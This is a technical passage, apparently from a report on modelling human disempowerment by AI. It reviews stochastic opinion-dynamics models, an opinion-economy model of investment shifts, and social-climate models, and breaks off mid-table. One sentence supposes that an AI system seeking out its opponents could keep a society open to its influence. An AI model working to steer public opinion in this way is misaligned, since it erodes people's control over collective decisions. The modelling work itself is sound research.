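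In a group of $N$ people who can all copy one another, each person copies a randomly chosen person at rate 1 and switches opinion spontaneously at rate $a$. As before, the average share of supporters, $c$, follows $dc/dt=a(1-2c)$ and always settles at an even split.

Individual populations can behave very differently. In the long run, a population moves from $n$ supporters to $n+1$ as often as it moves back. The probabilities $P(n)$ therefore satisfy

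$$\frac{P(n+1)}{P(n)}=\frac{(N-n)(n+r)}{(n+1)(N-n-1+r)},\qquad r=aN.$$

The number $r$ is the rate of spontaneous change divided by the rate at which one person copies another particular person, which is $1/N$. If $r=1$, the fraction equals 1 for every $n$, so all levels of support are equally likely. If $r$ is below 1, having one supporter is less likely than having none, and probability piles up at the two ends. For a large population, $c$ approximately follows the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $r$:

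$$f(c)\;\propto\;[c(1-c)]^{r-1},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2r+1}}.$$

The table gives the results for $a=0.0002$.

| People | $r$ | Standard deviation of $c$ | Time with over 90% on one side | Time with support between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 67% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.29 | 20% | 20% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 0.11 | almost none | 63% |

The equation for the average gives 50% in every row, but only the largest population is usually close to that value. Like the 500 people in the earlier simulation, the smallest population stays near unanimity for long periods, because few dissenters remain for anyone to copy. At $a=0.0002$, the correlation between present and later support takes 1,700 updates per person to halve. Someone who watched 1,000 people for a few hundred updates per person would probably see a stable consensus and could easily think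 it was permanent.

### Fluctuations in larger populations

Whether these swings persist in a large population depends on how the copying rate scales with population size. In the version above, each person copies at a fixed total rate, so $r$ grows in proportion to $N$. In the other common version, each person copies every other person at a fixed rate, so people copy more often in a larger population and $r$ stays constant. *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* (2013) calls these versions extensive and non-extensive, and notes that the noise disappears in very large populations only in the extensive one.

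*Continuous transition from the extensive to the non-extensive statistics* (Kononovicius and Ruseckas, 2014) connects the two versions by letting people copy each of their contacts at a fixed rate. If the average number of contacts grows as $N^\alpha$, then $r$ grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1/2$, $r$ is only ten times as large in a population 100 times as large. The paper's formula agreed well with simulations of up to 3,000 people.

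The extensive version seems more realistic for a whole country, because people in large countries don't have proportionally more contacts. With ten million people and $a=0.0002$, the standard deviation of support is below one percentage point. Individual randomness therefore matters mainly in small or divided populations, or where people almost never change their minds independently.

The swings are larger when some people have many more contacts than others. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, simulated 2,500 people with an average of eight contacts each. The value of $a$ below which the population swings between near-unanimous states was almost three times as high on a very unequal network as on an ordinary random one. They also found that on unequal networks the correlation between present and later support decays at two different speeds.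 A modeller with only a long record of average opinion could use this to detect that one variable is not enough.

### Adding noise to the equations

One can put the missing randomness back without returning to individuals. Each switch changes $c$ by $1/N$, and about $N[a+2c(1-c)]$ switches happen per unit of time. Their random effects partly cancel, which leaves a noise term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$:

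$$dc=a(1-2c)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{a+2c(1-c)}{N}}\;dW,$$

where $dW$ is a small random step with mean zero. The noise is strongest at an even split and almost vanishes near unanimity.

The system-size expansion simplifies this further by treating $c$ as the deterministic solution plus a fluctuation of order $1/\sqrt N$, with the noise strength calculated from the deterministic solution alone. For the 50,000 people in the table, this gives a standard deviation of 0.112 instead of 0.109. For the 1,000 people it gives 0.79, which is impossible because the standard deviation of a share between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5. The expansion fails here because it requires the population to stay near the deterministic solution, and the population of 1,000 rarely does.

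Peralta, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic pair approximation treatment of the noisy voter model*, extend the method to networks. They group people by their number of contacts and treat the number of supporters in each group and the number of active links as random variables. Expanding around the deterministic steady state again fails at small $a$, where it gives negative densities of active links.

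Their second version relies on the contact-weighted average $\omega$ varying slowly while everything else adjusts quickly. The plain average stays close to $\omega$, and the density of active links stays close to $4\rho_s\,\omega(1-\omega)$, where $\rho_s$ is the density's deterministic value at an even split. This version expands only the small, fast deviations from these values in powers of $1/\sqrt N$.

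Peralta and colleagues tested both versions on six networks of 2,500 people who had four contacts on average. The second version was very accurate for every $a$ on the four random networks, including one where a few people had 50 contacts and everyone else had two. Both versions failed on a ring and a square grid, where people interact only with those nearby.

The correction can be large. If everyone has four random contacts and $a=0.0001$, the deterministic pair approximation gives an active-link density of 0.33, while the second version's formula gives 0.14. A coupled model that used the deterministic value to measure diversity would overstate disagreement between contacts by more than a factor of two.

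The second version also gives the value of $a$ below which near-unanimity is the most likely state:

$$a_c\approx\frac1N\,\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle^2}\,\frac{\langle k\rangle-2}{\langle k\rangle-1}.$$

In the earlier example, where 10% of people have 40 contacts and the rest have four, this is $2.6/N$, compared with $1/N$ when everyone can copy everyone.

### Waiting times between stable states

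In the noisy voter model, nothing holds a population on one side except a shortage of people to copy. Conformity can create two truly stable states, and a population then has to leave one of them against the pull of its own majority. In the earlier conformity model, average opinion $x$ about relying on AI settles where $x=\tanh(Jx+h)$. For a finite version, let each person reconsider at rate 1 and choose to favour AI with probability $[1+\tanh(Jx+h)]/2$. The long-run probability of an average opinion $x$ is then roughly proportional to $e^{-NF(x)}$, with

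$$F(x)=\frac{1+x}{2}\ln\frac{1+x}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}\ln\frac{1-x}{2}-\frac{J}{2}x^2-hx.$$

The valleys of $F$ are the stable states, and the peak between them is the unstable one. To change sides, a population has to cross the peak by chance. If the peak is higher than the starting valley by a barrier $\Delta F$, the average waiting time is about

$$T\approx A\,e^{N\Delta F},$$

where $A$ depends on the shape of the valley and the peak. At $J=1.5$ and $h=0$, the barrier is 0.115 and $A$ is about 11. A population of 50 changes sides after roughly 3,600 updates per person and a population of 100 after 1.1 million. With 200 people, it takes more than 100 billion.

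The waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier, so small errors in a reduced model cause large errors in the predicted waiting time. If a modeller estimates $J$ at 1.6 when the true value is 1.5, the predicted waiting time is about 40 times too long for 100 people and over 1,800 times too long for 200. Fabiani and colleagues had the same problem in their work on financial bubbles.

Outside pressure, $h$, lowers the barrier between opposition to AI and support for it well before it removes the stable state of opposition. In the deterministic model, that state disappears only at the fold, $h=0.21$. But at $h=0.1$, a population of 100 switches from opposition to support after roughly 900 updates per person. At ten updates a year, that takes about 90 years, compared with more than 100,000 years at $h=0$.

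Researchers often treat such long-lasting states as permanent. Avitabile and colleagues, for instance, analysed consumer lock-in as a steady state of their reduced model, although in the simulation it is only metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but eventually ends. This simplification is reasonable for consumer behaviour over a few years. Over the decades that matter for disempowerment, a modeller would need to estimate how long the state is likely to last before treating it as permanent.

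### Tipping from one community to the next

These waiting times, which seem to rule out chance tipping a whole country, assume that everyone responds to the national average. If people respond mainly to their own community, the barrier depends on the size of the community. The first of ten separate communities of 100 people would change sides after about 115,000 updates per person, while a single well-mixed population of 1,000 would take around $10^{51}$. A model with one national average could therefore make a loss of influence look permanent when it could be reversed community by community.

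*Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues, 2021) studies such cascades. In its first model, people are either active or inactive in a collective action, such as a riot. At each step, a person switches with a fairly high probability if at least half of their contacts are in the opposite state, and with a low probability otherwise.

The smallest example has ten people in two communities of five. A transition from at most two active people to at least eight began every 256 steps on average and took about 19 steps. The first community became active before the second in 53% of transitions and after it in 41%. Helfmann and colleagues attribute the difference to two people in the first community who share a contact in the second. Two active people can sway their shared contact more easily than that contact can sway both of them.

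They also calculated the committor, which is the probability that a population will complete the transition before falling back. With five people active in both cases, it was much higher when only the first community was active than when only the second was, so total support alone does not determine the risk of tipping.

A larger example has 95 people in four communities arranged in a ring. Transitions happened every 627 steps and took about 79 steps, usually spreading from one community to a neighbouring one. The most inward-looking community was the most likely to change first. The smallest community had the largest share of outside contacts and often changed back when it changed alone. The two examples use different switching probabilities, so comparing their waiting times does not show the effect of population size.

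In another model, green opinions encourage green behaviour, but widespread green behaviour makes green opinions seem less necessary. When the model included two communities, both usually changed their opinions before either changed its behaviour. If opinions about AI also changed before behaviour, a political variable based on behaviour would respond late to changes in opinion.

Helfmann and colleagues estimated these probabilities from many short simulations, so they did not have to wait for complete transitions. But the larger example took 40 million short simulations. It also needed four coordinates, equal to the number of communities, so this method will often give a coupled model more cultural variables than the one or two it can include.

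### Minority clusters

Bounded confidence lets a minority survive beside a majority whose opinion is too far away to influence it. Suppose 90% of people hold opinion 0.7, 10% hold 0.1, and people are influenced only by opinions within 0.2 of their own. The average is 0.64, although nobody holds that opinion. A dominant source at 0.8 pulls the majority to 0.8 but cannot influence the minority, so the average ends at 0.73. A model that starts everyone at the average of 0.64 would instead predict that everyone ends at 0.8, with no opposition left to start a reversal.

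The chance that two random people are close enough in opinion to listen to each other is a more useful aggregate than the variance. It is 0.82 in this population and would be 0.50 for two equal camps that ignore each other. Adding the variance would not be enough, for the same reason as in the earlier equations with selective listening.

An equation for the whole distribution of opinions retains minority clusters, but it can overstate how long the division lasts. If people's opinions also change slightly at random, each cluster wanders, and clusters merge when they come close enough to influence each other. Larger clusters wander more slowly because more of the individual changes cancel out, and in an infinite population clusters do not wander at all.

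*Clustering in co-evolving opinion dynamics* (Zimper, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, 2026) models this process with equations that keep the noise. Each person has an opinion and a position in a social space, which represents things like party and ideology. People move towards others within a distance of 0.1 and shift their opinions towards those people's. With the noise used in the simulations, a cluster of 250 people typically wanders by 0.1 in 1,000 units of time, while a cluster of 250,000 would take a million units to wander as far.

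Their reduced equations describe only how people and opinions are distributed over social space. When opinions do not affect social positions, the density of people $p(x)$ at position $x$ follows

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[p\,(b*p)\big]+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(\sqrt p\,\xi\big).$$

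The first term draws nearby people together, where $b*p$ is their combined pull. The second spreads them out, and the third adds random fluctuations $\xi$ that vary over space and time. This is a stochastic partial differential equation because it has both spatial derivatives and noise. A second equation tracks the density weighted by opinion, which gives the average opinion at each position, and a third equation helps calculate the noise.

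Zimper and colleagues compared 1,000 runs of these equations with 1,000 simulations of 1,000 people. The number of clusters, the degree of clustering and the spread of opinions agreed closely. A version of the equations with simplified noise, similar to the system-size expansion, matched the simulations noticeably less well at long times.

The equations were less accurate when opinions also affected social positions, so that people moved towards those on their own side and away from opponents. Zimper and colleagues close the equations by assuming that people at the same position share the same opinion. This assumption fails at the start if opinions are randomly mixed, and again when clusters with opposite opinions meet. In a test where the social space had two preferred regions, about 90% of the simulated populations eventually formed a single cluster, but only about 80% of the runs of the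 reduced equations did, so the equations overestimated the chance of a lasting division by roughly a factor of two.

Computing time for the reduced equations does not depend on the number of people, while computing time for the simulation grows faster than the population. The reduced equations were also about 100 times faster than stochastic equations that track position and opinion together. They still describe culture with functions of social position, so a modeller would have to reduce these functions further, perhaps to the size and average opinion of the largest clusters, before linking them to an economy and a state.

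Zimper and colleagues ran their simulation and reduced equations starting from the answers 1,355 Americans gave in 1975 when a survey asked whether the government should cover medical bills. Both produced a single supportive cluster by 2016. The comparison uses snapshots for only three years, so it provides limited evidence about accuracy.

### Certainty and permanence of a loss

Noise changes the predicted effect of a dominant source in a small population. Suppose 1,000 people copy the source with probability $B=0.0001$ and switch spontaneously at rate $a=0.0001$. In the deterministic equation, agreement settles at 67%. In the finite population, agreement follows a Beta distribution with parameters of about 0.2 and 0.1. *Order book model with herd behavior exhibiting long-range memory* (2018) also gives the general form with unequal parameters. For 55% of the time, more than 90% of people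 agree with the source, and for 22% of the time, fewer than 10% do. If policy followed the majority, it would always match the source's position in the deterministic model, but would go against it a third of the time in the finite-population model.

With a million people and the same rates, agreement would rarely be more than a few percentage points from 67%, so the deterministic prediction would be reliable. But this calculation includes only chance events that affect people separately. A scandal or an update to a widely used AI model affects many people at once, like the outside events in Majmudar and colleagues' model, and its effect does not shrink as the population grows.

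Such shared shocks could reverse even a stable majority in a large country. If the pressure $h$ in the conformity model with $J=1.5$ varies randomly from year to year around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls below −0.21 about once every 56 years. Support for AI is no longer stable below that level, so a shock of this size that lasted long enough for opinion to respond would end a pro-AI majority that is permanent in the deterministic model.

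Shocks towards AI are equally likely in this example, so leaving out noise also makes existing opposition look more secure than it is. The two errors need not cancel in a coupled model. If a temporary majority let the state dismantle institutions that are hard to rebuild, human influence might not recover when opinion swung back. A model of average opinion alone could miss this permanent loss. To detect it, a modeller would have to run the coupled equations many times with both individual noise and shared shocks, and count the runs in which influence never recovered.

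## A full reduction of an opinion model coupled to an economy

Most of the reductions so far dealt with opinions alone. *Macroscopic approximation methods for the analysis of adaptive networked agent-based models* (Kolb, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) reduces a model in which opinions and an economy affect each other. The model describes a shift of investment from fossil fuels to renewable energy, but most of the steps of the reduction would also work for a shift from human to AI labour.

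### Households, contacts and two sectors

The model has 200 households with 2,000 links between them, or 20 contacts each on average (some figure captions give 10). Every household supplies the same amount of labour, owns capital in a dirty and a clean sector, and saves a quarter of its income. Its "opinion" is the sector it chooses for those savings. Capital can't move between sectors, and it wears out at 6% per unit of time.

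The dirty sector uses up a fossil resource, which becomes more expensive to extract as it runs out. The clean sector improves with experience, through a stock of knowledge $C$ that grows with clean output and depreciates at a rate of 10%. With $L$ for labour, $K$ for capital and subscripts for the sectors, the two outputs are

$$Y_c=C^{\gamma}\sqrt{L_cK_c},\qquad Y_d=b_d\sqrt{L_dK_d}.$$

The standard values are $b_d=4$ for dirty-sector productivity and $\gamma=0.1$ for the learning elasticity, so doubling knowledge raises clean output by 7%.

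Each household reconsiders its choice about once per unit of time by looking at a random contact. If both invest in the same sector, nothing happens. If they differ, the household drops the contact with probability $\varphi=0.5$ and links to a random household that invests as it does. Otherwise it may imitate the contact, with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-8\,\frac{F'-F}{F'+F}\big)},$$

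where $F$ is its own consumption and $F'$ the contact's. A household copies an equally well-off contact half the time, a contact who consumes twice as much 94% of the time, and one who consumes half as much 6% of the time. Kolb and colleagues chose the factor 8 to match evidence on how people imitate one another in repeated interactions. In addition, 5% of events are random choices of contact or sector.

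In the simulations, dirty investment pays better at first, and most households choose it. After about time 100, rising extraction costs make dirty investment less attractive, and clean investment begins to spread. By about time 200, the clean sector employs everyone.

### Solving the market constraints

The first step deals with wages and returns on capital. Workers can change sectors freely, so both sectors pay the same wage, and capital earns what one more unit of it would add to output after energy costs. The simulation makes the same assumptions, so solving these conditions algebraically adds no error. If $G$ is the remaining resource and $G_0$ the initial stock, the clean sector's share of labour is

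$$\frac{L_c}{L_c+L_d}=\frac{C^{2\gamma}K_c}{C^{2\gamma}K_c+b_d^2\,(1-0.1\,G_0^2/G^2)^2K_d}.$$

With equal capital in both sectors, $C=1$ and an untouched resource, this is 7%. Similar formulas give the wage, the resource use and the returns $r_c$ and $r_d$. Dividing one return by the other gives

$$\frac{r_d}{r_c}=\frac{b_d^2\,(1-0.1\,G_0^2/G^2)^2}{C^{2\gamma}}.$$

The amounts of capital have cancelled out, so moving savings from one sector to the other can't equalise the returns directly; only learning or depletion can. This ratio implies a gap between the returns even without random investment choices. Kolb and colleagues expected the returns to converge and attributed the lasting gap to those choices. Even if everyone invested in the clean sector until its knowledge reached a steady level, dirty capital would earn about 60% more than clean capital as long as the resource was plentiful.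 Depletion eventually reverses this, and dirty production becomes unprofitable when 32% of the stock is left.

### Pair approximation with rewiring

The second step replaces the network with three variables: the number of clean investors minus the number of dirty ones, the number of clean–clean links minus dirty–dirty links, and the number of active links, which here join a clean investor to a dirty one. The total numbers of households and links are fixed, so these variables determine the number of investors and links of each type.

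Take clean investors who imitate dirty ones. With $N_c$ clean investors, $[cd]$ active links and $[cc]$ clean–clean links, such switches happen at the rate

$$0.95\,(1-\varphi)\,N_c\,\frac{[cd]}{[cd]+2[cc]}\;p_{cd},$$

where 0.95 excludes the random events and $p_{cd}$ is the average probability of imitation. The fraction is the pair approximation's estimate of the chance that a clean investor's random contact is dirty. In a population that starts evenly split and randomly linked, with equal incomes, about 24 households switch by imitation per unit of time, and about 48 replace a contact.

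The effect of rewiring is easiest to see in a voter model without an economy. When opinions are evenly split, the pair approximation for the density of active links becomes

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{2\rho}{\langle k\rangle}\Big\{(1-\varphi)\big[(\langle k\rangle-2)-2(\langle k\rangle-1)\rho\big]-\varphi\Big\}.$$

The last term is new and accounts for the one active link that each rewiring removes. Disagreement between contacts can persist only if $\varphi$ is below $(\langle k\rangle-2)/(\langle k\rangle-1)$. Above this threshold, the network fragments into separate groups that agree internally.

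Households in Kolb and colleagues' model imitate only half the time when incomes are equal, so $1-\varphi$ in this equation becomes $(1-\varphi)/2$. If we ignore the random events, the fragmentation threshold for $\varphi$ is then 0.9 with 20 contacts and 0.8 with 10. At the standard $\varphi=0.5$ with 20 contacts, $\rho$ settles at 0.42, compared with 0.47 without rewiring, so the standard case is far from fragmentation.

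### From individual wealth to four totals

The model tracks the clean and dirty capital of each of the 200 households, which makes 400 variables. The third step replaces these with four totals: the clean and dirty capital held by clean investors and by dirty investors. Saving is proportional to income and depreciation to capital, so both can be summed across a group. But when a household switches groups, its capital moves with it, and the amount can't be calculated from the totals. Kolb and colleagues assume that the household owns its group's average. For example, if 150 dirty investors own 3,000 units of dirty capital, each one that switches takes 20 units of it to the clean group.

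They also replace the curve for imitation with a straight line and evaluate it for the average household in each group:

$$p_{cd}=\frac12-\frac{2\,(F_c-F_d)}{F_0},$$

where $F_c$ and $F_d$ are the average consumption of clean and dirty investors, and $F_0$ is a fixed reference value for their sum. The line is too steep for large differences. If the sum equals $F_0$ and dirty investors consume 67% more than clean ones, it gives certain imitation, while the original curve gives 88%. Anyone reusing the published equations should also check one detail. Kolb and colleagues describe a comparison of average households, but their printed formulas subtract one group's total income from the other's, which would favour whichever group is larger.

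Finally, they let the number of households grow without limit, which removes the random fluctuations. This works because imitation depends on relative differences in consumption, so splitting the same economy among more and smaller households leaves the imitation probabilities unchanged. If imitation depended on absolute differences, the step would work only if output scaled in proportion to labour and capital.

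The result is nine differential equations: three for the network, four for capital, and one each for knowledge and the resource. The simulation has 402 economic variables plus the whole network.

### Comparison with 50 simulations

Kolb and colleagues compared the nine equations with the average of 50 simulation runs. The equations stay within the standard error of the simulations before and after the transition. They also reproduce the transition itself fairly well, though slightly too early.

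The clearest error is in the dirty capital of clean investors, which has a much sharper peak in the reduced model than in the simulations, between about times 150 and 200. The error has little effect on the economy as a whole, since households own roughly ten times as much capital in the sector they currently invest in as in the other one.

Kolb and colleagues trace the false peak to the assumption of equal wealth within groups. In the equations, switching becomes attractive to all dirty investors at once, and each brings the average amount of dirty capital. In the simulation, poorer households tend to switch earlier, which spreads the transition out. Tracking the variance and skewness of wealth would probably help, but the variances alone would add at least four equations.

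The pair approximation introduces a second error. A household that has just switched still has the contacts of its old group, but the equations immediately give it the typical contacts of its new group. This hardly matters when few households switch, but during a fast transition much of the population has untypical contacts. The straight line for imitation may also make the transition too abrupt, although Kolb and colleagues do not mention this.

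Their comparison covers a single, favourable set of parameters. In a separate test, they found that simulations in which everyone is linked to everyone behave much like the adaptive network at $\varphi=0.5$. The pair approximation therefore had little to correct, so the good match is stronger evidence for the treatment of capital than for the approximation.

### Two stable economies

The reduced model has only nine equations, so Kolb and colleagues could look for tipping points directly. They held the resource at its initial level and followed the steady states as the learning elasticity $\gamma$ changed. Over a range of $\gamma$ bounded by two folds, the model has two stable steady states, one with mostly dirty investment and little clean knowledge, and one with mostly clean investment and high knowledge. Clean production builds knowledge, which raises clean returns and attracts more imitators,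 so a small difference in initial knowledge can determine which state the economy reaches.

The range shrinks as dirty-sector productivity falls, and at $b_d\approx1.4$ and $\gamma\approx0.030$ the two folds meet at a cusp and disappear. Below this productivity, investment shifts smoothly from dirty to clean as $\gamma$ rises, but above it the economy can remain locked into dirty production even though clean production would be more efficient. In that case, a temporary policy could have a permanent effect by pushing the economy past the boundary between the two states, and lowering $b_d$ at the same time would probably reduce the push needed.

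The standard parameters lie outside the range with two stable states, and only the dirty state exists while the resource is plentiful. As in the earlier conformity model, a finite population might also leave a stable state by chance.

### Fragmentation and a delayed transition

The network matters much more when households rewire more often. Kolb and colleagues averaged 200 simulation runs for each setting and found that at high $\varphi$, active links almost vanish and households shift to clean investment much later, even though clean capital already earns more. The shift is delayed because dirty investors have hardly any clean contacts left to imitate.

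More rewiring also leaves fewer occasions for imitation, which could have caused the delay by itself. To check this, Kolb and colleagues ran the fully connected version with the same reduction in imitation. That version made the transition considerably sooner, so most of the additional delay comes from fragmentation. A coupled model that contains only the share of clean investors and the returns on capital would not capture this effect.

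The pair approximation is least reliable in this situation. Demirel, Vazquez and colleagues (2012), in *Moment-Closure Approximations for Discrete Adaptive Networks*, simulated a voter model with rewiring in a population of 100,000 and found that the pair approximation puts fragmentation at far too high a rewiring rate. Close to fragmentation, the network consists of two large clusters joined by a few links. Someone who adopts the other cluster's opinion then disagrees with nearly all their contacts, so most active links belong to a few people, whereas the pair approximation spreads them evenly. Starnini and colleagues call moment closures, the family of methods that includes the pair approximation, particularly adept at describing critical behaviour in networks that change with opinions, but that seems too generous about the location of the threshold.

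Demirel and colleagues found that tracking groups of three people helped only a little, and that equations that distinguish people by their number of contacts did no better. The next order of approximation would need 29 equations.

Böhme and Gross (2010), in *Analytical calculation of fragmentation transitions in adaptive networks*, solved the problem differently, by following a single active link between two nearly separate clusters. Rewiring removes the link. If one of the two people adopts the other's opinion instead, that link becomes inactive but all of that person's other links become active. Böhme and Gross calculated whether these events increase or reduce the number of active links on average. When each person has three contacts, the threshold is 1/3, while the pair approximation gives 1/2. A refined version that allows for unequal numbers of contacts agreed closely with simulations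 of a million people. The method only works near the threshold, so a modeller could use it to check whether the nine equations are reliable for a given $\varphi$, but not to replace them.

Random change, which Kolb and colleagues include, is one of two features of real societies that make fragmentation less complete. *Noise in Coevolving Networks* (Diakonova, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2014) showed that when noise affects everyone, the sharp transition disappears and the network keeps breaking up and reconnecting.

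The other is that people can't or won't cut some ties, such as those with family. In *Localized active phase in the coevolving voter model with fixed links*, Jang, San Miguel and Min (2026) made a random fraction $q$ of links permanent. Once $q$ exceeds $1/(\langle k\rangle-1)$, the permanent links alone connect a substantial part of the population, and disagreement can persist there however much people rewire their other links. The pair approximation doesn't predict this outcome, but a closure that tracks groups of three does. If each household has 20 contacts, the threshold is about 5%, or roughly one permanent tie per household. Even a few such ties might shorten the delay that Kolb and colleagues found, though their model has none.

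### Adapting the model to AI

For a model of disempowerment, the two sectors could be firms run by people and firms run by AI, with the AI sector improving as it produces more. Households would copy contacts who grew richer by investing in AI, and their savings would change wages for everyone. The method is transferable because it combines local imitation with a shared market. In *Macroscopic description of complex adaptive networks co-evolving with dynamic node states*, an earlier paper from the same institute, Wiedermann, Donges and colleagues (2015) reduced a model of imitation among resource users to five equations. They point out that the three equations for opinions and links also apply to other problems if the modeller supplies suitable imitation probabilities.

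The market step needs more work because Kolb and colleagues' wage formula requires output to respond equally strongly to labour in both sectors, which is unlikely if AI runs one of them. A modeller would generally have to solve for the wage numerically at each step, unless the AI sector uses no labour, in which case everyone works in the other sector.

Other ways of coupling imitation to an economy would need different closures. In *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (2019), households copy the savings rate of the neighbour who consumes most. Because savings rates are continuous, a reduction would probably need an equation for their whole distribution. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) uses language models as households that exchange opinions and make economic decisions. A modeller would have to fit the equations for these households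 to simulations.

A bigger limitation of Kolb and colleagues' model is that culture changes mostly through households imitating better-off contacts. They conclude that this imitation cannot start a transition to clean investment, and that changing norms or policies would have to start it. Under the same rule in a model of AI, culture could delay the adoption of a profitable technology but never prevent it. A modeller could represent values by making households more willing to copy one choice than the other, whatever the difference in consumption.

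The model also has no dominant source. *Zealotry Effects on Opinion Dynamics in the Adaptive Voter Model* (Klamser, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2016) studies something close to a dominant source by adding zealots, people who never change their opinion, to a network whose members can replace their contacts. In a population of 800 with four contacts each on average, eight zealots spread their opinion to about 98% of people when this rewiring was rare. When the rewiring rate was above the fragmentation threshold, the zealots reached far fewer people because others cut their links to them. Zealots who deliberately linked to people who disagreed with them raised that threshold from 0.45 to 0.77. An AI system that seeks out its opponents might similarly keep a society connected and open to its influence.

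Klamser and colleagues reduced their model to three equations, but these have the usual error in the fragmentation threshold. When zealots had 20 additional contacts each, the equations predicted a threshold of 0.81, while the simulations gave about 0.50. With 15 contacts per person instead of four, the equations predicted 0.94 and the simulations gave 0.85.

There is no political module either. *The physics of governance networks* (Geier, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) simulates 500 resource users under 50 authorities, each of which either taxes overuse or ignores it. Authorities tend to copy others whose users harvest more in total. If a single authority always taxes overuse, sustainable use prevails whenever the tax takes at least two-thirds of the overusers' harvest. When authorities copy one another, no tax rate guarantees this, because overuse brings larger harvests at first and leniency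 can spread before the resource collapses. States could similarly relax limits on AI because their rivals are growing faster. However, the paper derives the critical tax rate only for the single authority and relies on simulations for the network of 50.

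## Opinion modules in climate models

Most climate projections take future greenhouse gas emissions as given, so they leave out people's reactions to warming. Social–climate models replace this fixed path with a small model of opinion or behaviour that responds to the simulated temperature and changes emissions. A model of disempowerment has the same feedback structure, and social–climate models provide a rare measurement of how much simplifying the opinion model changes the behaviour of the whole system.

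### The standard module

Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, divide people into mitigators, who limit their emissions, and non-mitigators. People sample others at random at rate $\kappa$. Someone who finds that the other behaviour pays better may switch to it, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. If $x$ is the share of mitigators,

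$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\kappa\,x(1-x)\big[-\beta+f(T_f)+\delta(2x-1)\big].$$

The bracket is the advantage of mitigating. It contains the net cost of mitigation $\beta$, the perceived cost of warming $f$, and a term for social norms, which favour whichever behaviour is more common with strength $\delta$. The other two formulas are

$$f(T)=\frac{f_{\max}}{1+e^{-\omega(T-T_c)}},\qquad T_f=T(t)+\frac{t_f}{t_p}\big[T(t)-T(t-t_p)\big].$$

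Perceived cost rises along an S-shaped curve, most steeply at the critical temperature $T_c$. People respond to a projected temperature $T_f$, which assumes that warming continues for $t_f$ years at the rate of the past $t_p$ years. If the world has warmed by 1.3 °C, including 0.2 °C in the past decade, people who look 25 years ahead respond to 1.8 °C. Emissions equal a baseline multiplied by $1-x$, and a simple Earth system model converts them into temperature.

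*Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (Shu and Fu, 2023) uses the same equation for $x$ with $\beta=\delta=1$, $f_{\max}=5$, $\omega=3$ and $T_c=2.5$ °C. With these values and 5% of people mitigating, mitigation starts to spread once projected warming exceeds 2.34 °C. Without norms, it would start at 2.04 °C. Once 95% mitigate, the norm supports mitigation, which then declines only if projected warming falls below 1.20 °C.

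Bury and colleagues start their simulations in 2014 with 5% mitigators. Warming peaks at 2.2 °C if people learn from one another very quickly and at 3.5 °C if learning takes a generation. The learning rate matters this much because it determines how long the transition takes. If the advantage of mitigating stayed at 2, mitigators would need 110 years to grow from 10% to 90% of the population at $\kappa=0.02$ and 11 years at $\kappa=0.2$, the lowest and highest learning rates in the study. Strong norms delay mitigation by decades but hardly speed it up later, because by then people's decisions depend mostly on the temperature.

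The coupling can reverse the effect of an intervention. Less sunlight always means less warming in the climate model alone, but in the coupled model it can raise the peak temperature, because slower warming gives people less reason to mitigate and emissions stay high for longer. Measures that soften AI's early effects on wages could similarly delay resistance to AI.

The factor $x(1-x)$ is again the mean-field approximation, and Bury and colleagues acknowledge that they assume uniform mixing. A modeller could lower $\kappa$ to correct for a small number of contacts per person, but no constant $\kappa$ would work for a population split into camps.

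Shu and Fu attach the equation to a model of forest dieback. They change only what people perceive, dropping the current temperature from $T_f$ and keeping the projected change, so a climate that is hot but stable gives people almost no reason to mitigate. With their parameter values and a constant temperature, mitigation survives only if more than 99.8% of people already practise it, whereas 55% would be enough with the formula of Bury and colleagues and a constant 2 °C of warming. In Shu and Fu's simulations, usually everyone or no one ends up mitigating, and the forest sometimes dies even though everyone does. In a few runs, the share of mitigators was still swinging between 0 and 1 after 200 years.

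### Effects on projected warming

Beckage, Gross and colleagues (2018), in *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change*, use a module without imitation. Extreme weather raises people's perception of risk, and the memory of it fades. The effect on emissions also depends on how common people think mitigation is and how easy they find it. Their climate model projects 4.9 °C of warming by 2100 without this module, and between 3.4 and 6.2 °C with it, across 766,656 combinations of parameters and equations. That range of 2.8 °C is not much smaller than the 3.5 °C range from varying the climate's physical sensitivity. Neither range shows how likely any value is, since both depend on which settings the researchers allowed.

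Warming depended most on whether changes in behaviour accumulated. When people drove less only while they were worried, warming stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 °C whatever the other settings. The full range appeared only when concern led to lasting changes, such as insulated homes or new regulations. Warming also depended on how people responded to extreme weather. It covered the full range when they responded strongly to the first few events, but only 3.6 to 5.2 °C when they responded only after many.

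For a model of disempowerment, this suggests that the link between modules deserves as much care as the opinion model itself. The same path of opinion would have very different effects depending on whether opposition to AI reduces its use only while the opposition lasts or produces laws that remain after people lose interest.

Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, add a political module. People support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral, and they move between these groups because of social pressure and, in some versions, what they notice about the weather. The carbon price responds to the balance of opinion, and a parameter for status quo bias determines how large a majority is needed to change policy. Policy can also change opinion, and clean technology becomes cheaper as people use it.

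Moore and colleagues ran this model 100,000 times and sorted the runs into five groups. Without any climate policy, warming would reach 3.9 °C.

| Group | Share of runs | Warming in 2091–2100 | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3 °C | Nothing distinctive |
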